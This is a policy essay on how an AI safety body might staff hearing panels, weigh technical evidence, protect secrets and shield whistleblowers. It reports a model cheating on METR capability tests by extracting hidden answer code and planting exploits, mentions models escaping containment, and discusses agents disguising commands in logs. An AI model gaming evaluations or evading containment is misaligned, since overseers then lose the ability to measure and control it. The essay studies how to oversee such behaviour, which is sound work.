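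Letting each side strike names can make a slanted pool worse. Suppose the body draws nine candidates, six who lean towards the developer and three who are neutral. The enforcement staff strike three of the six, and the developer strikes all three neutral candidates. The remaining three all favour the developer. A random draw of three from the same nine would produce such a panel only 24 per cent of the time. Strikes work well when most of the pool is acceptable and each side needs to remove only one or two people with a known grudge.

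Choosing who is in the pool therefore gives more influence than drawing panellists from it. Thomas proposes a good way to choose independent governors, which would also work for panellists. A candidate would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Industry could then block people it thought hostile or incompetent, but could not fill the pool with allies.

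Retired engineers and academics could supply the industry knowledge. A retired engineer no longer needs a promotion from a member company, but may own shares in one. In investor arbitration, FINRA has refused since 2015 to classify anyone who ever worked in the financial industry as a public arbitrator. An AI body that followed this rule could still appoint a retired engineer, but should count that person as the industry panellist.

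Academics may depend on developers for research money, free computing or access to models. Some of the best-known outside experts also have several roles. 李 reports that SAFA's working group has discussed Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Barnes runs METR, which assesses OpenAI's models. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. Both are highly qualified, but neither should judge a case against OpenAI because of their ties to the company.

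Panelists can come from outside AI safety. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS should set up confidential panels to review safety evidence that companies can't publish. A safety body could recruit from the same reviewers. For the 40 disputed runs, it could also recruit someone who investigates computer intrusions for banks or hospitals, because much of that case depends on network records.

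A sensible panel for the invented case would consist of an intrusion investigator, a retired AI engineer and a lawyer, who would chair it. None of them would work for a member, sit on the body's board or have helped to bring the charge. If members insist on involving a current engineer, that person could answer the panel's questions in front of both sides but would not vote.

Recusal rules deal with conflicts that remain after the pool is selected. Each panellist should disclose employers, shares, research funding and job discussions from the past five years. Panellists should step aside if they worked for the respondent or a close rival in the past two years, or if they still own shares in either, however long ago they left. Under FINRA's rules, a party has 15 days to object after learning of a panellist's appointment or of the facts behind the objection, and the chief hearing officer decides.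 An AI body could use the same procedure but also let the complaining employee object.

The restriction also has to cover jobs after the hearing, because a panellist who hopes to join the respondent has much the same conflict as one who has just left it. A two-year ban on working for any member would deal with this, but it would deter many of the people best qualified to serve. The body would have to pay panellists enough to make up for the jobs they couldn't take, which could be expensive given what AI engineers earn. Retired people would give up much less and would mainly need to sell their shares.

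## Whether the panel can judge technical evidence

If the body manages to seat an intrusion investigator, a retired AI engineer and a lawyer, none with ties to any member, the panel might be impartial and still get the technical questions wrong. Network records can settle whether an agent contacted a particular server on a particular day, but many disputes about AI safety are harder to settle.

A developer might defend itself with a clean test result, and the panel would have to decide whether the test was valid. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves outside it.

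The two sides may also disagree about whether a safeguard worked. If a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who can try 100 different wordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it, assuming each attempt is independent. The developer could accurately cite the first figure and the complainant the second.

The panel may also have to decide whether a model crossed a danger threshold, and the answer can depend on which scoring method the testers chose.

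### One model, three measurements

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

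The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its interim submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. METR got very different results depending on how it treated these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
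|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

If a safety body required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, METR's usual scoring would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the threshold, though the confidence interval extends well above it. The other two scorings would put the model over the threshold. Two engineers who agreed on what the model did in every run could therefore give the panel opposite answers if they used different scorings.

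The right way to score cheating depends on what the rule is for. Counting it as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much work the model can do without cheating. But if the rule is about dangerous hacking, a model that steals hidden source code has arguably shown the ability the rule is meant to catch. How to score cheating is therefore a question about what the rule means, and an engineer has no special authority to answer it.

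METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A panel could sensibly reason the same way, but it would want an independent verifier to check the scores the respondent supplied. It would also need to know that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR writes that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

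Rule writers can avoid some of these disputes by choosing the scoring method before anyone runs the test. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) compare this to medical trials, where researchers write down in advance what will count as a pass. Somebody will still have to decide which attempts were cheating, and METR's numbers also depended on how much cheating it detected. If the rule doesn't specify how to score the test, the panel should work out the result under each reasonable scoring. If every scoring leads to the same decision, the panel can move on. Otherwise it has to explain which reading of the rule it chose.

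The people who designed a test should not make the final decision on whether it was valid. Thomas would separate the enforcement staff from the technical staff who design the tests, which helps, but the enforcement staff will still be defending their own employer's test at the hearing. The panel should hear from someone who had no part in designing the test.

### What a majority vote adds

A majority of three panellists is right more often than any one of them if each is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent of each other. This follows from a result the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, which also shows that the majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

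With three members who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three panel members judge independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 64.8 per cent of the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single member.

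Independence is the doubtful part. All three panellists would read the same logs and the same verifier's report, so if an agent had disguised its commands, it might fool all of them at once. Suppose the evidence is sound 80 per cent of the time. When it is sound, each member is right 80 per cent of the time, and when it misleads, only 20 per cent. A majority of three is then right 89.6 per cent of the time on sound evidence and 10.4 per cent on misleading evidence, which gives

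0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

or about 74 per cent. The table shows what happens with larger panels.

| Panel size | Independent members, each right 80% of the time | Independent members, each right 60% of the time | Members who share evidence that is sound 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 74% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 77% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 80% |

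Adding panellists cannot raise the figure in the last column above 80 per cent, because a large panel almost always reaches the wrong answer when the evidence is misleading. Better evidence helps much more. If verification raised the share of sound evidence from 80 to 95 per cent, a panel of three would be right 86 per cent of the time. A body with a limited budget should therefore spend it on checking the records before adding panellists.

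The ceiling also depends on how easily the members are fooled. If each member were right half the time when the evidence misleads, a panel of three would reach 82 per cent. This is a good reason to include the intrusion investigator, who has probably seen altered logs before, even if he or she knows little about how companies train models.

### How often experts disagree about the same material

Nobody has measured how often panellists decide AI safety cases correctly, but we have good evidence on how often machine-learning experts agree with each other, from NeurIPS, a conference whose reviewers a safety body might recruit.

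In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and had both review the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 (26 per cent) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) adjusted the scores to account for how generous or strict each reviewer generally was. They concluded that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share.

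Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on the conference's 2021 submissions. The conference was by then more than five times larger, and this time the reviewers didn't know about the experiment. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

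Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. Of those who answered, 48 per cent said the paper was borderline, 45 per cent stood by their own committee's decision and 7 per cent thought the other committee had been right. Some disagreements were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

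The ethics results may be more relevant to a safety body. Reviewers could flag a paper that raised ethical concerns, but many were unsure what deserved a flag. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they had only three papers in common. Chance would have produced less than one overlap on average, so the flags had some basis. Still, a developer found at fault would have good reason to complain if a second panel were that unlikely to agree.

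The comparison between reviewing papers and judging violations is uncertain because the tasks differ. NeurIPS reviewers had to pick roughly the best quarter of submissions, partly on matters of taste such as novelty, while a safety panel has no quota and applies a rule. The panel could also spend weeks on one case and question witnesses, which should make its decisions more consistent. But its evidence may be harder to understand, because authors want reviewers to understand their papers, while a respondent may not want the panel to understand its logs.

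Agreement between panels would not prove that they were right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both chose the papers with the most references. In the example of shared evidence above, two separate panels of three would agree 81 per cent of the time, but they would be right in only 79 per cent of those cases.

A safety body could run its own version of the experiment before its first case. It could give several trial panels the same invented case file, including some forged logs, and compare their findings. Since the organisers would know the right answers, they would learn how often the panels were correct as well as how often they agreed. If the panels disagreed about what "outside system" means, the body could rewrite the rule before anyone was accused of breaking it.

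### Ways to bring in expertise

The simplest way to give a panel technical knowledge is to appoint an engineer to it. An engineer may notice that a log lacks a field it should have, or ask why a test used an old version of the model. But if the other two members always defer to the engineer on technical points, the panel is only as accurate as the engineer on those points. In Condorcet's example, where three members judge independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time, such deference lowers the panel's accuracy from 89.6 per cent to 80 per cent.

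An engineer on the panel may rely on something learned in a previous job that neither side has heard and that may be out of date. The panel's rules should require members to raise such knowledge during the hearing, so that both sides can respond to it. Experts usually have conflicts of interest as well.

English courts sometimes use assessors, who advise the judge on technical matters but have no vote. In disputes over collisions at sea, for example, experienced mariners advise the Admiralty Court on seamanship. The parties can't cross-examine an assessor. The Court of Appeal partly addressed this problem in *The Bow Spring* (2004) by calling on judges to show the parties their questions to assessors and the answers. A lawyer who chairs an AI hearing with two technical assessors should do the same, because otherwise advice that the developer or the complainant never saw could decide the case.

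The panel could instead appoint its own expert as a witness. US federal judges can do this under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets both sides question the expert. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists from different fields to review the research. They reported two years later that the research did not support the claim that implants caused the diseases at issue. Two years is too long for a case about a model already on sale, but a question about 40 test runs is much narrower and should take less time.

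Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges in the early 1990s and found that the outcome almost always matched the court-appointed expert's testimony. Whoever picks the expert therefore comes close to deciding the case, so the body should choose the expert by the same random draw as the independent verifier. The verifier could also serve as the expert, as long as both sides can ask about the findings.

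Australian courts often question opposing experts together, a method that lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Each expert first writes a report. The experts then meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. At the hearing they give evidence side by side, answer the judge's questions and can question each other, before the lawyers take their turn.

This method would work well for a dispute like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol. In a one-page joint statement, both experts could confirm that they accept the record of every run and disagree only about how to score cheating. But the method favours experts who argue quickly and confidently. An employee who brings a complaint may also be unable to afford an expert, in which case the body could pay for one from its general funds.

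### Mixed professions and split votes

*Who Can Say No?* suggests a body of five to seven people from different professions, with one member each from AI safety research; a field with mature accountability practices (such as public health); institutional investment; law or supervision; and an industry that uses AI. No laboratory or fund being judged would have a seat. The body would assess what companies publish about who can stop a dangerous project, not whether anyone had broken a rule, but a hearing panel could use the same mix of members. The paper discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

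People from different professions are less likely to make the same mistake, as Condorcet's argument requires, but they may also be worse at technical questions. Suppose a panel has one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time and four other members who are right 60 per cent of the time. If they vote independently, the majority will be right only about 75 per cent of the time, so the expert alone would do better.

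The case for mixing professions is much stronger when the panel decides whether managers acted reasonably or how large a penalty should be. A hospital safety manager may know more than an AI engineer about how a careful organisation responds to an alarm. A mixed panel could decide questions of conduct and penalty itself, and rely on an appointed expert for technical questions after hearing both sides question that expert.

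Whatever its membership, the panel should write down its reasons for each technical finding separately. A single vote on guilt can hide the fact that the members disagree about what happened. In the invented case, a violation requires that the agent reached the software server and that the server counts as an outside system. Three members might vote like this:

| Member | Did the agent reach the server? | Is it an outside system? | Was there a violation? |
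|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each question gets a majority of yes votes, yet two of the three members think the developer did nothing wrong. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, called the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. The body's rules should specify in advance whether the votes on each finding or the vote on the violation decides the case. Convicting a developer that most of the panel would clear seems hard to defend, so the vote on the violation should decide. The panel should still publish the votes on each finding so that other developers know most of the panel considers the server an outside system.

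For each finding, the panel should record the evidence, the scoring or test method, any disagreement between the experts, and what would have changed the result. Writing this down may expose a gap in the panel's thinking before the decision is final. It also gives an appeal body something to examine if it would otherwise defer to the panel on technical matters.

### The European alternative

The European Union gives its experts an advisory role and leaves the decision to officials. It began enforcing the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A case can go through these stages:

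1. A scientific panel of independent experts may alert the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level (Article 90). The Commission can also start without an alert.
2. The Commission requests documents and information from the developer (Article 91).
3. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92).
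4. It can ask the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also accept binding commitments from the developer (Article 93).
5. The developer has procedural rights, including a chance to comment before most measures (Article 94). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its answer (Article 101).
6. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

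According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the breach must be intentional or negligent.

The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and they serve in a personal capacity. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the experts contributed questions to a later round, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after the recent incidents in which the companies' models escaped. The AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what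 they had changed as a result. This is a good use of experts, because officials without technical training might not know what to ask for.

The European Commission's main advantage over judgment by peers is that no competitor votes on the outcome. It also has much stronger powers to get evidence than a private body would. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It could therefore run a disputed test itself and compare the results under each scoring method. In the shared-evidence example, this second source could catch some of the misleading evidence that would fool a panel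 of any size.

In return, the European procedure is somewhat less fair to the developer. The Commission investigates, writes the preliminary findings and then decides whether they are correct. An independent judge sees the case only after that decision. The developer responds in writing, within length limits and a deadline that can be as short as 21 days. This seems a worse way to settle an argument about how to score cheating than having the opposing experts question each other in front of the people who will decide.

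The developer also has no right to see the scientific panel's internal documents, so it might never find out if a third of the experts thought an alert was unjustified. The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, so an expert who helped issue an alert could later test whether it was right. Developers can object to an evaluator's lack of independence, and the Commission must consider the evaluator's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. But those checks mostly concern ties to companies, and an expert may also be reluctant to admit that a public warning was mistaken.

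The regulation treats complainants unevenly. If a company that builds products on a model complains about the model's developer, the Commission must let the company comment before closing the case without a decision against the developer. An employee who reports hidden escapes does not have that right under the regulation, although the AI Office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

Peers might still understand a developer's everyday practice better than officials do. Someone who ran tests at a rival company last year knows which shortcuts are common and which would alarm any competent engineer. The Commission can get some of that knowledge from its advisers, but officials make the decision and may misunderstand the advice. No developer appears to have contested a fine under these rules yet, so it is too early to know how often officials will misunderstand it.

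A US safety body could copy the scientific panel and the access powers without copying the Commission's double role. Its experts would suggest questions and tests to the enforcement staff, and a separate three-person panel would decide the case. Experts who had advised the staff could be questioned but could not serve as that panel's assessors or appointed experts.

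## Keeping secrets without hiding the case

Whether officials or a panel decide a case, some of the evidence they need will be secret for good reason. The 20,000 run logs in the invented case could contain the developer's testing methods, the commands an agent used to escape, clues to which employee complained, and messages from customers. Marking the whole file confidential would protect some of these secrets too little and others too much, because each has a different owner and must be kept from different people.

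| Secret | Whose it is | Who should not see it | Tools that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | The developer | Rivals, including panellists who work for one | Protective order; inspection room; closed session |
| Information that helps attackers, such as a working exploit | The developer and the potential victims | Almost everyone | Summary; inspection room; cleared panellists if the government has classified it |
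| An informant's identity | The informant | The respondent | Summary; closed session with a special advocate |
| Private data | The users | Anyone who doesn't need it | Redaction, backed by a protective order |

### Matching the tool to the secret

Courts mostly protect trade secrets with protective orders, like the one that restricted access to OpenAI's chat logs. The federal court in northern California publishes a model order for patent cases, where technology companies often face direct competitors. Under that order, outside lawyers and approved experts can read the most sensitive documents, but the opposing company's managers cannot. Each side learns the names of the other side's experts in advance and can object. Lawyers who have read the other side's technical secrets may not help draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

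Source code gets stricter treatment. Reviewers read it in a secured room, on a computer with no network connection, and may print only limited extracts. An AI body could use the same kind of room for model internals and exploits. The body should run the room itself, because a developer that ran it could watch which files the reviewers opened.

If nobody on the panel works for a member company, the panel needs few special measures to protect trade secrets. A risk remains if a rival brought the complaint and wants to read the evidence. The rival's outside lawyers could read it under a protective order, while its engineers would see only the decision.

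A protective order is less useful for an exploit, because it won't stop someone who steals the exploit from using it. The panel should first ask whether it needs to see the exploit. To decide whether an agent reached an outside system, the panel needs to know which system, when, and how the verifier can tell. It doesn't need instructions for repeating the act, so a summary will usually be enough. If the developer disputes the summary, all three panellists, not just the engineer, should read the original in the inspection room.

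Security-cleared panellists are necessary only when a government has classified the evidence, such as intelligence about who used a model in a cyberattack. Clearance can take months, so the body should have a few cleared people in its pool before a case arrives. It shouldn't require clearance for every case, because that would let officials veto panellists they disliked. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court left decisions about clearance largely to the executive branch.

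Redaction works best for private data, because the panel rarely needs a user's name, but it can still fail. In 2006 the internet company AOL released millions of search queries with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. In 2023 Sony gave a court documents with figures blacked out in marker pen. The figures were still legible in the scans, and the development budgets of two of its video games became public. A panel should therefore limit who can read even redacted logs, and have the verifier's program find the relevant conversations so that nobody has to read the rest.

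Someone other than the developer also has to decide whether a claim of secrecy is justified, because a developer that can label its own documents secret has an incentive to label too many. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a system for research papers that would also work for these hearings. Authors publish their evidence by default. If publication would be dangerous, they show the evidence to a confidential panel, which can rule that it isn't sensitive enough to be kept confidential. The authors also publish their reasons for each redaction. If they won't show the evidence even to the panel, they may still mention their claim, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

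For a hearing, this means a developer could not clear itself with evidence it refused to show anyone. A neutral hearing officer should rule on each claim of secrecy, and the developer should have to explain what harm would follow if a particular person saw a particular document.

### What rivals could learn from a hearing

A case about a suspended model might reveal how much computing power the developer has, when it plans to release its next model and which customers it fears losing. If employees of rival companies hear this, the hearing itself could break antitrust law, even if nobody agrees to fix prices.

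In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), cardboard box makers had told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged particular customers. The Supreme Court held that the exchange was illegal because it tended to stabilise prices. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a claim against oil companies that had shared detailed salary data. The court considered how current and specific the information was and whether the public could see it. Evidence about a developer's next model would be the riskiest kind to share because it would be current, specific and private.

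US guidance used to describe a safe way for health-care companies to exchange data on prices and wages. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. Officials withdrew the guidance in 2023, but a body with about a dozen members, a few of them much larger than the rest, would have struggled to meet its conditions anyway.

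The companies can take some comfort from the White House Accord, which approves of regular meetings to set safety standards. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, compares this to a "soft antitrust waiver" but warns that officials could still prosecute any coordination they came to dislike. That seems right. Approval for discussing standards also doesn't obviously extend to reading a competitor's internal records.

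The safest arrangement is for employees of member companies to see only the published decision. The body's own staff, the verifier and an outside panel would handle the evidence. Industry board members would get the same text as everyone else, on the same day.

### When the accused cannot see the evidence

A developer will usually have seen the evidence against it, because most of that evidence comes from its own computers. The likely exceptions are material that would identify an informant, another company's trade secrets, and government intelligence. British courts have faced this problem in terrorism cases, where the government may rely on "closed" material that the accused is not allowed to see. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the accused person's interests in the sessions he cannot attend.

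The procedure works like this:

1. The accused sees the open part of the case and discusses it with the special advocate.
2. The special advocate then reads the closed material. From that point, the two may communicate only with the court's permission.
3. The special advocate argues that the accused should get more of the material, or at least a summary, which lawyers call a gist.
4. In a closed session, the special advocate questions the government's witnesses and challenges its evidence.
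5. The judge may write an open judgment and a closed one.

In its guidance in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), the Court of Appeal adds that special advocates can discuss problems with the government's lawyers and consider whether more documents are needed.

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called *AF (No 3)*. The government suspected three men of involvement in terrorism and put them under control orders, which severely restricted their freedom. In the open case against AF, the government alleged links with Islamist extremists, and he showed that his links with the people named were innocent. The rest of the case was closed. A judge found that AF's special advocates had done everything they reasonably could, but to no effect, because he couldn't tell them how to answer accusations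 he had never heard.

Special advocates can often expose contradictions or unreliable sources, but they can't supply an alibi or an innocent explanation that only the accused knows. Nine judges therefore held that the accused must have enough information about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The hearing can then be fair even if the detail and sources of the evidence remain secret. But if the open case consists only of general assertions and the closed material is decisive, the hearing is unfair, however strong that material.

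The judges drew on a European Court of Human Rights decision from earlier that year, which illustrated the difference. If the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can try to prove that he was elsewhere. AE, one of the other men in *AF (No 3)*, had learned mainly that he was alleged to have "a considerable jihadi pedigree", which he could do little but deny.

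The government's best argument was that disclosure is pointless if the accused could not possibly have an answer. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, had some sympathy with this, because the government only had to show reasonable suspicion. But he thought it unsafe to rely on judges to recognise such cases, and he worried that people punished without an explanation, and their families, would resent it. In the lower court, Lord Justice Sedley had called it "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing one side. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because he had to follow the European decision, which he thought was wrong.

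The rule's drawback is that the government may abandon a measure to protect its secrets, as it did when it withdrew the control orders on AF and AE rather than tell them more. The rule also does not cover every dispute. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to apply it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. But in 2010 the Court of Appeal had applied it to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, after the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with the bank. A developer whose main product is suspended is in a position closer to the bank's than to the officer's.

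American law gives companies similar, if weaker, protection. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the US government had ordered a Chinese-owned company, on national security grounds, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

Governments also tend to ask for more secrecy than they need. Baroness Hale observed in an earlier appeal by AF that authorities often find they can disclose more when a court presses them. In Bank Mellat's case, the Treasury persuaded the Supreme Court to hold a closed session, which the majority afterwards found had made no difference. Like the British courts, an AI panel should therefore make whoever wants to withhold evidence choose between disclosing enough of it and doing without it.

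### The employee who complained

In the invented case, *AF (No 3)* would entitle the developer to know which 40 runs the enforcement staff say it should have reported, when they happened and which systems the agents reached, but not who complained. Unfortunately, the details of the runs may identify the complainant.

Suppose 60 employees could open the test logs, 12 of them opened at least one of the 40 disputed runs, and only 3 opened all 40. As soon as the developer received the list of disputed runs, it could use its access records to narrow the search to three people. Removing the employee's name from the complaint would hardly help conceal their identity.

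A better plan is to use the complaint only as a lead. The enforcement staff copy all 20,000 logs, so their request doesn't reveal which runs interest them. They then search the whole set for outside connections. If they find the 40 runs and 15 others that the employee never saw, the charge can list all 55, which matches nobody's reading history. The evidence is now the developer's own records, so the panel can decide the case without hearing from the employee or learning their name. Routinely copying every member's logs would hide the source even better, because the developer couldn't be sure that anyone had complained.

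This works for facts that a log records, but not if the employee says that a manager gave a spoken instruction not to report the escapes. The developer can't answer that claim without knowing who gave the instruction, roughly when, and in what words. If only two people were in the room, those details identify the informant. The enforcement staff would then have to find other evidence, persuade the employee to testify openly, or drop that part of the charge. They should explain this to the employee before the investigation starts.

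A special advocate could help in less extreme cases. Before reading the closed material, the advocate could ask the developer whether any current or former staff had a grudge and what they might have misunderstood. The advocate could then question the employee in a closed session about their motives and their opportunities to see the logs. The developer's usual lawyers could do this too, under an order not to tell their client, but they would have to keep advising that client every day without revealing anything they had learned.

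Employees who lose their anonymity need legal protection, but employees of AI developers in the United States have only limited protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no single federal law covers all whistleblowers. The federal law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer who warns of a danger that no law yet forbids may have no protection.

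California's SB 53 was meant to fill part of this gap. It protects reports that a developer has broken the act, and warnings about catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the protection mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's expert group recommended adding contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Tam notes that Connecticut has also passed whistleblower protections.

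For a peer-staffed hearing, whom an employee may report to matters as much as the danger threshold. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private safety body. Such a gap can leave an employee unprotected. Paul Somers lost his job after complaining to his managers about suspected securities violations. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation did not cover him because he hadn't told the SEC.

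A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger, even if that danger breaks no law. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If Congress also creates a safety body, it should explicitly protect reports made to that body.

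Without waiting for Congress, the body could adopt membership terms that forbid retaliation, treat any attempt to unmask an informant as a separate violation, and stop members from enforcing confidentiality agreements against people who report to it. Those agreements are an obstacle to reporting. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a main reason for the bill.

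Rules like these can't remove the fear altogether. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to report a problem can tell who is right.

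### Does confidentiality make people more candid?

Some peer reviewers keep their findings from the public for a different reason. They think people will admit mistakes to colleagues only if nobody else finds out.

The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. INPO's inspectors, some of them on loan from other plants, grade each plant. INPO's president then presents the results to the utilities' assembled chief executives, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers but not its customers.

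*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditor, GAO, reports INPO officials' argument that publication would make staff less open and utilities more defensive. They said a utility that feared bad publicity would aim for the legal minimum rather than the excellence INPO wanted. GAO also found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, had decided not to issue about 12 safety notices in two years because INPO had already alerted the industry. That was about 6 per cent of the notices it would otherwise have issued. INPO's notices were private, so the plants got the warnings but the public didn't. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already alerted the industry.

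An advocacy group sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for access to INPO reports in its possession, and lost. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the government may withhold commercial information that a company gives it voluntarily and would not normally publish. If an AI body voluntarily gave its findings to a government agency, the agency could probably withhold them from the public in the same way. The agency might also never receive the findings. Replying to a records request, the NRC stated in *NRC FORM 464 Part I* (2019) that INPO did not give it access to one set of reports on operating experience.

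American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns at the end of the 1980s than at the start, and Rees gives INPO much of the credit. The NRC also became stricter in those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from its secrecy.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania offers evidence for both sides. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years without much success. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure eventually worked, but only after a public regulator had acted. People living near the plant had not known about INPO's earlier warnings.

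The same argument has gone on in medicine for decades. Nearly every US state bars patients who sue from obtaining at least some records of hospital peer reviews. In an influential early case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge reasoned that doctors would not criticise each other honestly if a patient's lawyer could use their words in court. Critics reply that this secrecy also keeps future patients from learning that a doctor is incompetent and may harm them.

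The evidence that secrecy produces tougher reviews is weak. Susan Scheutzow compared state laws in 1999 and found no sign that hospitals in states with stronger secrecy protections reported more disciplinary actions against doctors. In 2009 the campaign group Public Citizen found that nearly half of US hospitals had never reported one to the national database in its more than 17 years. Some of those hospitals were small and may have had nothing to report. Others may have kept restrictions to 30 days or less because they only had to report longer ones.

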